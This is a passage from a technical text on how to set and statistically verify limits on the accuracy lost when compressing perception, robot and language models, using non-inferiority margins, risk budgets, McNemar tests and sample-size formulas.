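M1 can also become outdated. If a carmaker adds a better radar, the camera model may prevent fewer collisions than before, and the old margin may exceed the model's remaining benefit. The FDA had the same problem with heart attack drugs. As general care improved, fewer patients died, so a drug could prevent fewer deaths. The margin for a later drug, tenecteplase, therefore limited the ratio of its death rate to that of the existing drug, alteplase. Alteplase reduced deaths to at most 0.78 times the placebo rate, and keeping half of that reduction meant a rate of at most 0.89 times placebo, so deaths with tenecteplase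 could be at most 0.89/0.78, or 1.14, times those with alteplase. An accuracy budget of 1% is far looser, because it lets the errors of a 99% accurate model double.

The quality of the test matters more in a non-inferiority trial than in a trial meant to show a difference. Careless work usually makes two treatments look more alike, which can make a non-inferiority trial falsely succeed, whereas it makes the other kind of trial fail. Two drugs can also perform equally because neither worked. Similarly, easy daytime images or wrong labels can make a compressed model look closer to its reference than it is.

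Engineers can easily check whether a test would detect a loss of accuracy by running a deliberately damaged model on the same test set. If the results do not distinguish the damaged model from the reference model, the test could not have detected a similar loss in the compressed model either. The damaged model serves the same purpose as a placebo group, which drug developers can rarely add to this kind of trial.

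### Drift across releases

A margin limits one comparison, but manufacturers update their models repeatedly. If each release may lose 1% of the previous release's accuracy, five releases can leave

0.99⁵ = 0.951,

or 95.1% of the original accuracy. A model that started at 99% would end at 94.1%, and its error rate would have risen from 1% to 5.9%, although every release met the limit.

Drug researchers call this bio-creep. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for software that classifies patients. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update could lose up to 5 percentage points on one measure if it improved the other.

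In one simulation, each update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the next update did the reverse. Every pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so ten updates would lower them by 6.25 points, more than the margin. When the approval policy compared each update only with the last approved version, both measures consistently drifted and ended significantly worse than they started.

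Comparing every update with the original version prevents this but lets the software lose later improvements. In another simulation, the proposed updates improved 15 times and then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. The policy that compared updates only with the original performed about as badly as approving everything, because even the declining versions compared well with the original.

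Feng and colleagues controlled drift by comparing each update with every version approved before it, but a stricter policy can also delay good updates. When the updates alternately improved and declined, comparing them with the last approved version gave the best average performance.

Compression can cause drift even within one release, for example if an engineer prunes a model, quantizes it and then adapts it to a cheaper chip, but compares each version only with the one before. The engineer can prevent this by measuring the total loss from the model that underwent the original safety tests. A limit on harm gives further protection because it stays the same however many versions there are.

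### From a risk limit to an accuracy-loss budget

Suppose a car has one hazardous encounter per 10,000 km, in which it must detect a pedestrian to avoid a collision. Suppose also that its makers accept at most one harmful miss per 10 million km. The car will have 1,000 hazardous encounters over that distance, so the probability of a miss in each must stay below

1/1,000 = 0.001.

If the reference model misses the pedestrian with a probability of 0.0006, compression can add at most 0.0004. The budget is therefore 0.04 percentage points, measured per encounter. In general, if E is the number of hazardous encounters per kilometre, R the acceptable number of harmful misses per kilometre and q₀ the reference model's miss probability, the budget is

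B = R/E − q₀.

The table compares this budget with the two usual limits, applied to the share of encounters in which the model detects the pedestrian.

| Permitted loss | Miss probability per encounter | Harmful misses per 10 million km |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.0006 | 0.6 |
| 0.04 points | 0.0010 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% relative | 0.0016 | 1.6 |
| 1% relative | 0.0106 | 10.6 |

Even the strict automotive limit of 0.1% would allow too many misses in this example. Across a million cars that each drive 10,000 km a year, using the full budget of 0.04 points would add 400 harmful misses a year, raising the total from 600 with the reference model to 1,000. Whether this increase is acceptable depends partly on what laws and safety standards allow, and no calculation can settle it.

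The result is also sensitive to the encounter rate. With one encounter per 20,000 km, the miss probability could be as high as 0.002, and the budget would grow to 0.14 points. With one per 5,000 km, the limit would be 0.0005, and the reference model would exceed it. The budget would be negative, and the engineers would need a better model before they could consider compression.

An encounter must be defined before it can be counted. Borg and colleagues, whose simulated braking system SMIRK detects pedestrians, apply their requirements to objects whose time to collision, as measured by radar, is less than four seconds. A shorter threshold would count fewer but more dangerous encounters, while a longer one would include many in which the driver has plenty of time to react. The calculation is valid only if the encounter rate and the miss probability use the same definition.

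Some misses do no harm because a driver or another sensor prevents the collision. If c is the share of misses caught this way, the permitted miss probability rises to R/(E(1 − c)). For the 1% limit to be safe enough in the example, the driver or other sensor would have to catch about 91% of the model's misses. A carmaker could defend a 1% budget with evidence that they do.

Like an accuracy budget, a risk limit needs a separate value for each dangerous condition. Suppose a model's probability of missing a pedestrian is 0.0002 by day and 0.0034 at night, and a quarter of the hazardous encounters happen at night. Its average miss probability is 0.001, although it is 17 times as likely to miss a pedestrian at night as by day.

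Aviation engineers derive limits in much the same way. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) concerns a system that detects runway signs while an aircraft taxis. The engineers use a fault tree, which traces how component failures could combine into an accident, to assign the detection system its share of the acceptable risk. The average probability that the system misses a sign must be below 0.0002 per taxi operation. This limit applies to the whole system, but its neural network examines single images, so the engineers must also work out how often the network may be wrong on an image.

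### From frame errors to encounter errors

A camera records many frames during an encounter, and missing a sign in one of them rarely causes an accident. The runway system confirms a sign only after x detections, so over n frames it fails once it has missed the sign in n − x + 1 of them. With ten frames and three required detections, for example, it fails after eight misses.

If misses in different frames are independent, a detector that misses 20% of frames would fail to confirm about 0.8 signs in 10,000, which is within the limit of 2. If compression raised the frame miss rate to 25%, it would fail to confirm about 4.2 in 10,000. This 5-point increase would multiply the number of missed signs by more than five. The same increase could be harmless with more frames or a lower confirmation threshold, so a budget for frame-level accuracy loss has to be set for each system.

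Cars often use a tracker, which keeps track of objects between frames and can compensate for a few missed detections. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes one that loses an object after nine misses in a row. If the object is a stopped car ahead, five further misses, making 14 in a row, lead to a crash.

If each frame has an independent miss probability p, the probability of missing 14 given frames is p¹⁴, which is below 0.001 when p is below about 0.61. A detector that missed 60% of all frames would therefore pass, which is absurd.

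The mistake is to assume that misses are independent. Successive frames show almost the same scene, so whatever hides a pedestrian in one frame probably hides them in the next. A person in dark clothes against a dark hedge may stay invisible to the detector throughout the encounter. The table gives an example in which the detector misses every frame in a few encounters and 5% of frames in the rest.

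| | Reference model | Compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with every frame missed | 0.06% | 0.12% |
| Frames missed in other encounters | 5% | 5% |
| Frames missed overall | 5.06% | 5.11% |
| Miss probability per encounter | 0.0006 | 0.0012 |

Compression has doubled the number of missed pedestrians and broken the limit of 0.001. Frame accuracy has fallen by less than 0.06 points, which would meet even a 0.1% budget. In the other encounters, the chance of 14 independent misses in a row is too small to affect the result.

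A requirement on short sequences of frames accounts for some of this correlation. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues required that, in 99% of five-frame sequences, the detector miss each pedestrian within 80 metres at most once. They also allowed a frame miss rate of up to 7% within 50 metres. If misses were independent, a detector with that miss rate would meet the sequence requirement in only about 96% of sequences, so the sequence requirement is stricter in that case. But it doesn't limit misses in the remaining 1% of sequences, where the detector could miss a pedestrian in all five frames.

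*The missing link* (2021) proposes a separate "linking expression" for each hazard and condition, which bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence using the probabilities of errors in single frames. The expression has to change with the condition because fog, for instance, may cause long runs of misses, while daylight causes isolated ones. The hazard also determines which errors matter. A car turning left across traffic can detect an oncoming vehicle in every frame and still misjudge its speed if it repeatedly gets the vehicle's position wrong.

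The most direct solution is to count failures per encounter. Engineers can replay recorded approaches to pedestrians through each model with the tracker, then count how often each combination loses the pedestrian for too long. This requires no assumption about independence, but it needs many more recordings because an entire encounter counts as one test case. The number of recordings needed depends on the statistics of the comparison.

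A replay still cannot show how the car would react. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes simulations that added perception errors to a driving system. In one test with a pedestrian, the size of the position error had little effect on safety, but losing track of the pedestrian more often made the car less safe. In another test, the system failed even with perfect perception because its driving decisions were poor. In other scenarios, the car handled frequent tracking errors more easily than infrequent ones. More perception errors do not always mean more danger, so a limit based on harm must eventually account for the car's behaviour.

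### Limits on how far paths can spread

In a closed-loop test, the model's outputs steer the system and so change the model's next inputs. *Controller-aware Perception Neural Network Pruning for CPS Safety Optimization* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical version of this idea to choose a pruned model. The method calculates every state a vehicle could reach, given its starting states and perception errors, and limits how far apart those states can be.

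At each time step k, the possible states form a reachable set X[k]. A state can include the vehicle's position and heading. The diameter of the set is the distance between its two most distant states, and the safety measure is the largest diameter over a fixed period:

D = max over k of max ‖x₁ − x₂‖, with x₁ and x₂ in X[k].

D is the maximum diameter of the reachable sets. If D is greater than the lane's width, no controller can guarantee that the car stays in its lane under the worst errors.

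Suppose, as a simplification, that steering halves the spread at each step and perception errors then add 0.2 metres. A spread of 1 metre falls to 0.7, then 0.55, and settles at 0.4. But if the controller reacts too late, so that the spread grows by 10% at each step before the same 0.2 metres is added, 1 metre becomes 1.3, then 1.63, and more than 41,000 after 100 steps. A small change in accuracy or delay can therefore make a stable system unstable.

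Chen, Song and colleagues tested YOLOv8, a common object detector, with a simple formula that estimates an object's distance from the size of its bounding box. They measured each pruned version's average distance error and computing time, and used both to calculate the spread for two mathematical vehicle models, one of a small model racing car and one of a car with cruise control. The limits were 9 for the racing car and 49 for cruise control.

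| Pruning method | Spread, racing car | Spread, cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| Network slimming | 8.54 | 46.46 |
| Pruning with the DepGraph method | 490.18 | 227.86 |
| Eight variants of structured pruning | 11,455 to 258,083 | 222.52 to 228.55 |

All ten versions for the racing car had about 49 million weights, so their size did not indicate the difference. Only network slimming, which removes channels identified as unimportant during training, met the limit. A version with almost nothing removed had 68 million weights and a spread of 3.18.

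The huge spreads probably reflect detectors that had stopped working. Three methods have exactly the same value, 258,083, which suggests that their distance error had reached its maximum. The comparison is good evidence that the choice of pruning method matters, but weaker evidence about accuracy losses of 0.1% or 1%.

The calculation also begins with an average, in which each detected object contributes its relative distance error and each missed object counts as an error of 100%. A detector that misses 5 of 100 objects and estimates the distance of the other 95 with an error of 2% has an average error of 6.9%. Another detector that finds all 100 with an error of 6.9% has the same average, so at equal speed the calculation would give both the same spread, even though only the first misses objects.

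The researchers excluded partly hidden objects, so a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car would not affect the result. They also used distance errors from ordinary road images to represent errors in the racing car's own position. The result is therefore a worst case only for the assumed size of error, and a real car's error can be larger.

The researchers used limits of 9, 20, 27 and 60 for the same racing car in different experiments, mainly to test how quickly their software could find a suitable model. They did not derive these limits from the harm a mistake would cause. A carmaker could do so by calculating the limit from the widths of the lane and the car, and by using a cautious bound on the perception error rather than its average.

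The search software saves time by predicting the spread from the amount of pruning. For network slimming on the racing car, the predictions were off by about 5% on average, which is roughly the gap between 8.54 and the limit of 9. Engineers should therefore calculate the final model's spread directly before relying on a pass this close to the limit.

### Accept, reject or defer

Testing every compressed version in closed loop takes a long time, especially on a physical robot. *Predict Before You Deploy* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces PreDE, a method that tests a few versions fully and uses the results to judge the rest. The paper applies it to world action models, which control a robot's movements and predict how the scene will change. The procedure has four steps.

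1. Test several quantized versions in closed loop. Label a version acceptable if its success rate is at most 1 percentage point below the reference model's. Label it degraded if the loss is at least 2 points and also more than twice its standard error, a measure of chance variation. Leave the others unresolved.
2. Give each version the same recorded observations as the reference model and measure the average difference between their actions.
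3. Take the largest difference among the acceptable versions as the acceptance threshold, and the smallest among the degraded versions as the rejection threshold.
4. For a new version, measure the difference on the same recordings. Accept the version if it is at or below the acceptance threshold, reject it if it is at or above the rejection threshold, and defer the decision if it lies between them.

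For the Cosmos Policy model, the thresholds were 0.022 and 0.097. A new version with a difference of 0.019 was therefore acceptable under the rule. It then succeeded in 98 of 100 simulated attempts, compared with 97 for the reference model.

Xu and colleagues applied the rule to 28 new versions of two models before testing them. They reached a decision on 21 versions and deferred the other seven. All 21 decisions matched the later results. Of the deferred versions, three were acceptable, three remained unresolved and one lost 33 percentage points. A deferred version may be badly damaged, so engineers need to test it in closed loop before using it.

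The number of bits was a poor predictor of performance. A 3-bit version of Cosmos Policy with a separate scale for every 128 weights succeeded in 97.40% of attempts, while a 3-bit version with one scale per channel succeeded in 20.05%.

The thresholds do not transfer between models either. A 3-bit version of another model, Fast-WAM, lost 5.4 points with an average action difference of 0.0154, while a 3-bit version of Cosmos Policy lost 0.5 points with a larger difference, 0.0179. An average also does not show when the errors occur. An error of a few millimetres may not matter while a robot arm crosses empty space, but it can make the arm miss a cup as the gripper closes.

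The 21 correct decisions are less impressive because many cases were easy. Each of the six rejected versions of Cosmos Policy failed all 100 of its attempts. A simple rule that accepted every version with at least 4 bits would also have accepted no degraded version, but it would have rejected five acceptable ones. PreDE's advantage in this test was recognising more of the usable low-bit versions, though it left some undecided.

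The 1-point tolerance is also finer than the tests can reliably measure. In 100 trials, one point is one success. On a physical robot, a 3-bit version picked up a cup in 17 of 20 trials, and the reference model did so in 19. These results are compatible with anything from a 31-point loss to an 11-point gain.

PreDE connects a technical measurement to success at a task, which is closer to harm than image accuracy is. But the tolerances of 1 and 2 points are still round numbers, and a failed task is not always harmful. In the robot trials, one 2-bit version knocked the cup over, while another did not approach it. Both count as failures, but only the first would have spilled hot coffee. To derive the tolerances from harm, engineers would have to count dangerous failures separately and use a risk calculation to set a limit on them.

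### What makes a limit conservative

Engineers often call a limit conservative when they believe it overstates the danger. Safety factors, backup systems and faster responses can all support that claim, but each can also mislead.

The effect of a safety factor depends on where engineers apply it. In the risk calculation, halving the budget from 0.04 to 0.02 percentage points lowers the permitted miss probability from 0.0010 to 0.0008. Halving the acceptable risk lowers the permitted probability to 0.0005, which the reference model already exceeds. An engineer could describe either as a safety factor of two, so a safety claim should state which quantity the factor applies to.

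The FDA discourages automatic discounts such as "take half" when developers estimate M1. It prefers adjustments for specific uncertainties, based on data where possible. Engineers could do the same by choosing a cautious value for each uncertain number. If hazardous encounters might be as frequent as one per 8,000 km, the permitted miss probability falls to 0.0008. If the reference model's miss probability might be as high as 0.0007, the budget for compression is the remaining 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points. This is a quarter of the original budget, and anyone can see which assumptions reduced it.

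Redundancy justifies a larger budget only if the backup works when the model fails. If a camera and a radar each miss 1% of pedestrians independently, both miss the same person in 1 of 10,000 encounters. If the radar misses half of the pedestrians that the camera misses, perhaps because they are partly hidden, both fail in 50 of 10,000. Engineers therefore need to test the backup on the cases that the compressed model misses, including those it misses only because of compression.

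A second sensor does not always provide a backup. In SMIRK, the radar must detect an object before the camera model classifies it, so a miss by either prevents braking. If each independently missed 1% of pedestrians, the system would miss about 2%.

*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving: A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) notes that a monitor less complex than the main perception system can detect only some of its errors. Making the monitor more sensitive may also cause more false alarms and unnecessary stops. The risk calculation should use the share of the main system's dangerous misses that the monitor catches, not the monitor's average performance on all errors.

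The most tempting argument for allowing a larger accuracy loss is that compression often makes the model faster, which is often why it was compressed. A faster model shortens the stopping distance, so it can prevent some collisions. It also examines more frames during an encounter, although this helps little if it misses the same pedestrian in all of them.

Suppose that, in 10,000 encounters, the reference model misses 6 pedestrians and detects 3 others too late for the car to stop. A compressed model misses 8 but responds faster and detects only 1 too late. Both models lead to 9 collisions, so the faster response makes up for the lost accuracy. If the compressed model turns out to be no faster than the reference model, it also detects 3 too late and leads to 11 collisions.

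Regulators differ on when such an advantage should count. The FDA allows a wider M2 for a drug with an important advantage, such as fewer serious side effects. The European Medicines Agency does not let developers widen the margin for an expected advantage. They have to demonstrate the advantage first, and regulators can then weigh it against the loss.

The European approach suits compressed models better, because compression does not reliably make them faster. On the robot that Xu and colleagues tested, a 4-bit version reduced the response time from 2,030 to 1,485 milliseconds, but a 3-bit version increased it to 2,404. Chen, Song and colleagues included computing time in their safety measure, but measured it on a powerful desktop graphics card, not a car's computer. Even when compression does reduce computing time, the reduction may have no effect if the controller acts only at fixed intervals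 and the uncompressed model's answer already arrived in time for the next one.

The comparison with medicine also fails in one respect, because a patient who takes a slightly less effective drug may benefit from its milder side effects, while a pedestrian gains nothing from a cheaper chip in someone else's car. A lower price or a longer battery life is therefore a weak reason to accept more collisions. A shorter stopping distance, if engineers have measured it in the finished car, is a better reason because it protects the people whom the lost accuracy endangers.

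## How many test cases does a claim of negligible loss need?

A limit on accuracy loss is useful only if a test can show that the compressed model meets it. Any test uses a finite sample, so the measured loss differs from the true loss by chance. To show that a model meets a strict limit, engineers need enough test cases to make this error much smaller than the limit.

### Counting flips

When two models run on the same test cases, each case has one of four results. The table gives an example from *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama-3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. The compressed version stored its attention cache, the intermediate values it keeps from earlier text, as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers.

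| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model right | 9,487 | 1,241 |
| Reference model wrong | 1,042 | 13,512 |

The reference model answered 10,728 questions correctly (42.43%) and the compressed model 10,529 (41.65%). The 9,487 questions that both got right count towards both totals, so they cancel when one total is subtracted from the other. The 13,512 that both got wrong count towards neither. The whole difference comes from flips, the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If x cases flip from right to wrong, y flip from wrong to right, and n is the number of cases, then

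net loss = (x − y)/n = (1,241 − 1,042)/25,282 = 0.79 percentage points.

The flip rate, f = (x + y)/n, is 9.0%. It determines how precise the measurement is. If the models are equally accurate, the standard error of the net loss is

√(f/n),

which is 0.19 points here. An engineer who treated the two accuracies as results from separate sets of questions would calculate 0.44 points, because that calculation ignores how often the models succeed and fail on the same questions. Testing the models on separate sets would take more than five times as many questions per model to reach the same precision.

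A compressed model can match its original's accuracy even when the two differ on which questions they get right in many cases. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collects 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In one of them, which used 198 geography questions, the compressed model got 34 wrong that the original got right and 34 right that the original got wrong, so their accuracy was identical. The standard error of the difference is 4.2 points, so this result is compatible with a true loss of almost 7 points.

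### Testing whether a model got worse

If compression has not changed accuracy, a flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact one-sided McNemar test calculates the probability, p, of getting at least x losses in x + y tosses. With 10 flips, of which 8 are losses, it is

p = (45 + 10 + 1)/2¹⁰ = 0.055,

where 45, 10 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get 8, 9 and 10 losses. By convention, a loss is statistically significant if p is below 0.05, so this one narrowly misses.

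For the model with the 8-bit cache, chance alone would produce about 1,142 losses among the 2,283 flips, with a standard deviation of 24. The actual number was 1,241, which is more than four standard deviations higher (p = 0.000017). The table compares this version with three others that Kübler and colleagues tested.

| Version | Flip rate | Cases lost | Cases gained | Net loss (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
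| Unchanged model, run again | 1.3% | 163 | 168 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| 8-bit floating point | 8.7% | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention cache | 9.0% | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 | 0.000017 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | 1,816 | 1,378 | 1.73 | Below 10⁻¹⁴ |

Even running the unchanged model a second time flipped 1.3% of its answers, nearly all in mathematics. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and a long calculation can amplify the difference. Changing the hardware or software that ran the model flipped 2.4–2.8% of answers, also without a significant loss of accuracy.

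A fixed threshold works badly in these cases. Kübler and colleagues applied two rules of thumb from earlier work, one that ignores losses of up to 2 points and one that treats a flip rate of 5% or more as a sign of damage. The 2-point rule missed the losses from both the 8-bit cache and the 4-bit weights. The flip-rate rule caught both but also flagged the 8-bit floating-point version, which had lost no accuracy. In a model with 70 billion weights, the McNemar test detected a loss of 0.29 points (p = 0.025) that both rules missed.

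The exact test is weak when there are few flips, as there often are in a rare condition. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated that with up to 100 pairs of results, the false-alarm rate of its two-sided form was usually below 3%, although the test allows 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which counts half the probability of the observed result. For 8 losses in 10 flips, this lowers p from 0.055 to 0.033. The mid-p version has no guaranteed limit on false alarms, but its rate stayed below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they examined. The exact test is the less cautious choice for a safety check because it misses more real losses, even though statisticians call it conservative because it rarely raises a false alarm.

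### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a test set has 100 pedestrians at night. The compressed model misses 7 that the reference model detected and detects 3 that the reference model missed. The McNemar test gives p = 0.17, so the loss is not significant. But the measured loss is 4 percentage points, and the result is compatible with a true loss of about 9 points. Reporting "no significant loss" would be correct, but it would not show that the model is safe to use.

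A smaller test makes it easier to conclude that the loss is negligible. With four flips, p cannot fall below 1/16, or 0.0625, even if all four are losses. A test set that produces four flips or fewer therefore cannot show a loss that is significant at the 0.05 level, however badly compression has damaged the model.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains that an ordinary significance test measures the evidence against an assumption of no difference. If the evidence is weak, there may be no difference, or the test may have been too small to detect one. No test can show that a difference is exactly zero, but a test can rule out differences large enough to matter.

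*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (Patodiya, 2026) compares two compressed models that write code, one with 3 billion weights at about 5 bits each and one with 7 billion at about 3 bits. Of 542 programming tasks, 48 were solved only by the smaller model and 45 only by the larger. This is no sign of a difference (p = 0.84), but the 90% confidence interval, the range of true differences compatible with the result, runs from 2.4 percentage points worse for the smaller model to 3.5 better.

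### Non-inferiority and equivalence tests

A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the compressed model is worse by at least the margin, and requires evidence against it. Engineers choose the margin before the test, ideally from the harm a mistake would cause. They then calculate the measured loss and its standard error, SE, and accept the model only if

measured loss + 1.645 × SE < margin.

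With the factor 1.645, a model whose true loss equals the margin has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, and the chance is lower if the loss is larger. A test with too few cases has a large standard error, so the model fails. The engineer who wants to use the compressed model therefore has to collect enough evidence.

An equivalence test also rules out an improvement larger than the margin. It consists of two one-sided tests, one in each direction, and both must succeed. They do so when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. With Patodiya's margin of 3 points, the smaller code model was non-inferior, because it was at most 2.4 points worse, but not equivalent, because it could be 3.5 points better. Patodiya acknowledges choosing the margin after seeing the data. With a margin of 2 points, the smaller model would have failed both tests.

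A model can be significantly worse than the original and still pass. The next table applies both kinds of test to the counts from Kübler and colleagues.

| Version | 90% interval for the loss (points) | Significantly worse? | Non-inferior, 1-point margin? | Non-inferior, 2-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point | −0.35 to 0.26 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8-bit attention cache | 0.48 to 1.10 | Yes | No | Yes |
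| 4-bit weights | 1.37 to 2.10 | Yes | No | No |

The version with the 8-bit cache has a measured loss of 0.79 points, so it would meet a one-point budget if only the measured loss counted. But it fails the non-inferiority test because its true loss could be as high as 1.10 points.

For a safety claim, non-inferiority is usually the right test, because an improvement in the detector doesn't need to be ruled out. Engineers who want to show that compression barely changed the model might prefer an equivalence test, but equal accuracy is weak evidence of that. In Singh's geography example, the compressed model had the same accuracy as the original but differed from it on a third of the questions.

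*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the stricter 95% interval, which lowers the risk of wrongly accepting a model from 5% to 2.5% and requires about 27% more cases.

### The sample-size formula

Before collecting data, engineers can calculate how many cases a non-inferiority test will need. Suppose the compressed model is truly as accurate as the reference model. Its measured loss will still vary around zero with a standard error of √(f/n), and will be below 0.84 standard errors 80% of the time. For the model to pass at that point, the margin m must be at least 1.645 + 0.84 standard errors. Solving for n gives

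n = ((z_α + z_β) × √f / m)²,

with z_α = 1.645 and z_β = 0.84. The 80% is the test's power, its chance of accepting a model that deserves to pass.

Singh used this formula with flip rates from the 1,707 published comparisons. The median flip rate was 12%, so a margin of 2 points requires

n = (2.486 × √0.12 / 0.02)² ≈ 1,855 cases.

Halving the margin from 2 points to 1 point quadruples the required number of test cases, to 7,420. The table gives Singh's results for both margins, as well as results from extending the formula to 0.1 points and to an equivalence test.

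| Comparisons | Flip rate | 2 points | 1 point | 0.1 points | 1 point, equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, difficult science questions | 4.8% | 749 | 2,993 | 299,000 | 4,150 |
| All benchmarks, median | 12.0% | 1,855 | 7,420 | 742,000 | 10,280 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 14.0% | 2,164 | 8,656 | 866,000 | 11,990 |
| All benchmarks, upper quartile | 22.5% | 3,478 | 13,909 | 1,391,000 | 19,270 |

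The last column is larger because Singh's formula underestimates the cases needed for an equivalence test. Singh presents the counts as giving 80% power, but a model can fail an equivalence test by appearing too good as well as too bad. The measured loss lies within 0.84 standard errors of zero, on either side, only 60% of the time, so the test has 60% power. Singh's z_α of 1.645 is correct, but reaching 80% power requires raising z_β from 0.84 to 1.28, which increases the number of cases by about 39%. Knopov and Shvai (2026) derive the larger z_β in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, and Lakens also uses it. Singh's counts are correct for a non-inferiority test.

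The number of test cases needed depends on the flip rate, not directly on the difficulty of the questions. GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs only about a third as many cases, because compression flipped fewer of its answers. These flip rates all come from language models, and a pedestrian detector's may be very different. Engineers can measure the detector's flip rate in a small pilot test and put it into the formula.

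An accuracy-loss limit of 0.1 percentage points is very hard to verify. ImageNet's 50,000 test images are enough only if the flip rate is below about 0.8%. Kübler and colleagues found a higher flip rate than that when they ran an unchanged language model twice.

The counts also assume that compression causes no true loss. If there is a true loss, the gap between it and the margin replaces m in the formula, because the test has to distinguish the two. At a 12% flip rate and a margin of 1 point, a model that loses 0.5 points needs about 30,000 cases, and one that loses 0.8 points needs about 185,000. Quantization software that stops at the first version within its limit tends to return models whose loss is close to that limit, so engineers who intend to show that the loss is below 1 point should set the software's limit much lower.

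### Rare conditions

The formula applies separately to each condition. With 500 pedestrians at night and a flip rate of 12%, the smallest margin that a test can support with 80% power is

2.486 × √(0.12/500) = 0.039,

or about 3.9 points. A 1-point margin needs about 7,400 such pedestrians. If they appear in 0.5% of frames, engineers would have to record about 1.5 million random frames to find enough of them. If the flip rate at night is higher than average, at 20% for example, the same 500 pedestrians support a margin of only 5 points.

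A few hundred cases are still enough to reveal a severe loss. If, in a test of 500 pedestrians, a compressed model misses 200 that the original detected and detects hardly any that the original missed, the problem is obvious without a statistical test. It therefore makes sense to run a small test of each dangerous condition first and to collect thousands of cases only for versions that pass.

Budgets derived from harm can be much smaller than 1 percentage point. In the earlier risk calculation, the reference model missed a pedestrian in 0.06% of hazardous encounters, and compression could add at most 0.04 percentage points. If the compressed model has the same miss rate but never misses the same pedestrians as the reference model, the flip rate is 0.12% and the formula requires about 46,000 encounters. At one hazardous encounter per 10,000 kilometres, collecting them would take more than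 460 million kilometres of ordinary driving.

### The bound after zero failures

Engineers sometimes test a system many times and see no failure at all. If the true failure probability is p and the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n cases without a failure they can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below

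3/n.

If a model detects 500 pedestrians at night without a miss, its miss probability could still be as high as 0.6%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the limit in the risk calculation, engineers would need about 3,000 hazardous encounters without a single miss. But a reference model that misses 0.06% of pedestrians would get through 3,000 encounters without a miss only about 17% of the time. An acceptable model would usually fail the shortest possible test, so engineers need to plan a longer one that allows a few misses.

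The same bound can apply to lost detections, the cases that the reference model gets right and the compressed model gets wrong. If a compressed model loses none in 300 cases, the true share of lost detections is below 1%, and so is the net loss. This test needs far fewer than 7,420 cases because it applies to a model that almost never changes an answer. If 12% of answers flipped and about half of those flips were losses, 300 cases without a loss would be practically impossible.

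For whole vehicles, the number of test cases becomes unmanageable. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, estimated how much labelled data it would take to show directly that a car's perception is safer than a human driver. They started from at least 250 million kilometres per fatal accident in Germany, applied the zero-failure bound and required the automated car to be 10 to 100 times safer. Even under their most favourable assumptions, the test would need 1.5 trillion labelled frames and cost more than €1 trillion.

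Redundancy could reduce the number of test cases needed. If two detectors fail independently and the acceptable probability that both fail is one in a million, engineers need to show that each fails less than once in a thousand cases. That takes about 3,700 cases per detector, compared with 3 million for the pair as a whole. But Gottschalk and colleagues found correlations of close to 0.6 between the errors of image classifiers, even when the networks had different designs and training data. Engineers who want to test the detectors separately must therefore show that their failures are independent, which also requires data.

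### Correlated frames and repeated runs

All these calculations assume independent cases, but neighbouring video frames are not independent. Suppose compression changes the result in 10 encounters, with 8 pedestrians lost and 2 gained, so that p = 0.055. If an engineer counts five almost identical frames from each encounter, there are 40 losses and 10 gains, and p drops to 0.000012, even though the evidence is still the same 10 pedestrians. Kübler and colleagues give the same warning about running a language model several times on one question, and they average the repeated scores for each question before comparing the models.

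In a non-inferiority test, this mistake makes the standard error too small, so a damaged model can pass. *Design effect in multicenter studies* describes a standard correction, the design effect, which is the factor by which correlation multiplies the number of cases needed. For k frames per encounter, with a correlation of r between their flips, it is

1 + (k − 1)r.

With 30 frames per encounter and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 15.5. A set of 7,420 frames is equivalent to only about 480 independent frames. Testing for a 1-point margin at a 12% flip rate therefore needs 115,000 frames from about 3,800 encounters. Recording more frames of each encounter hardly helps, since even with unlimited frames per encounter, the test would still need about 3,700 encounters.

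Another correction is to use an adjusted McNemar test, which first averages the gains and losses within each group of related observations. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* used this test in a medical study where each patient and a relative answered several related questions, so the pairs of answers were not independent. For the 10 encounters above, the adjusted test gives a statistic of (8 − 2)²/10 = 3.6, however many identical frames each encounter has. The ordinary test on 50 frames gives (40 − 10)²/50 = 18. The threshold for a significant two-sided result is 3.84, so only the ordinary test's result is significant.

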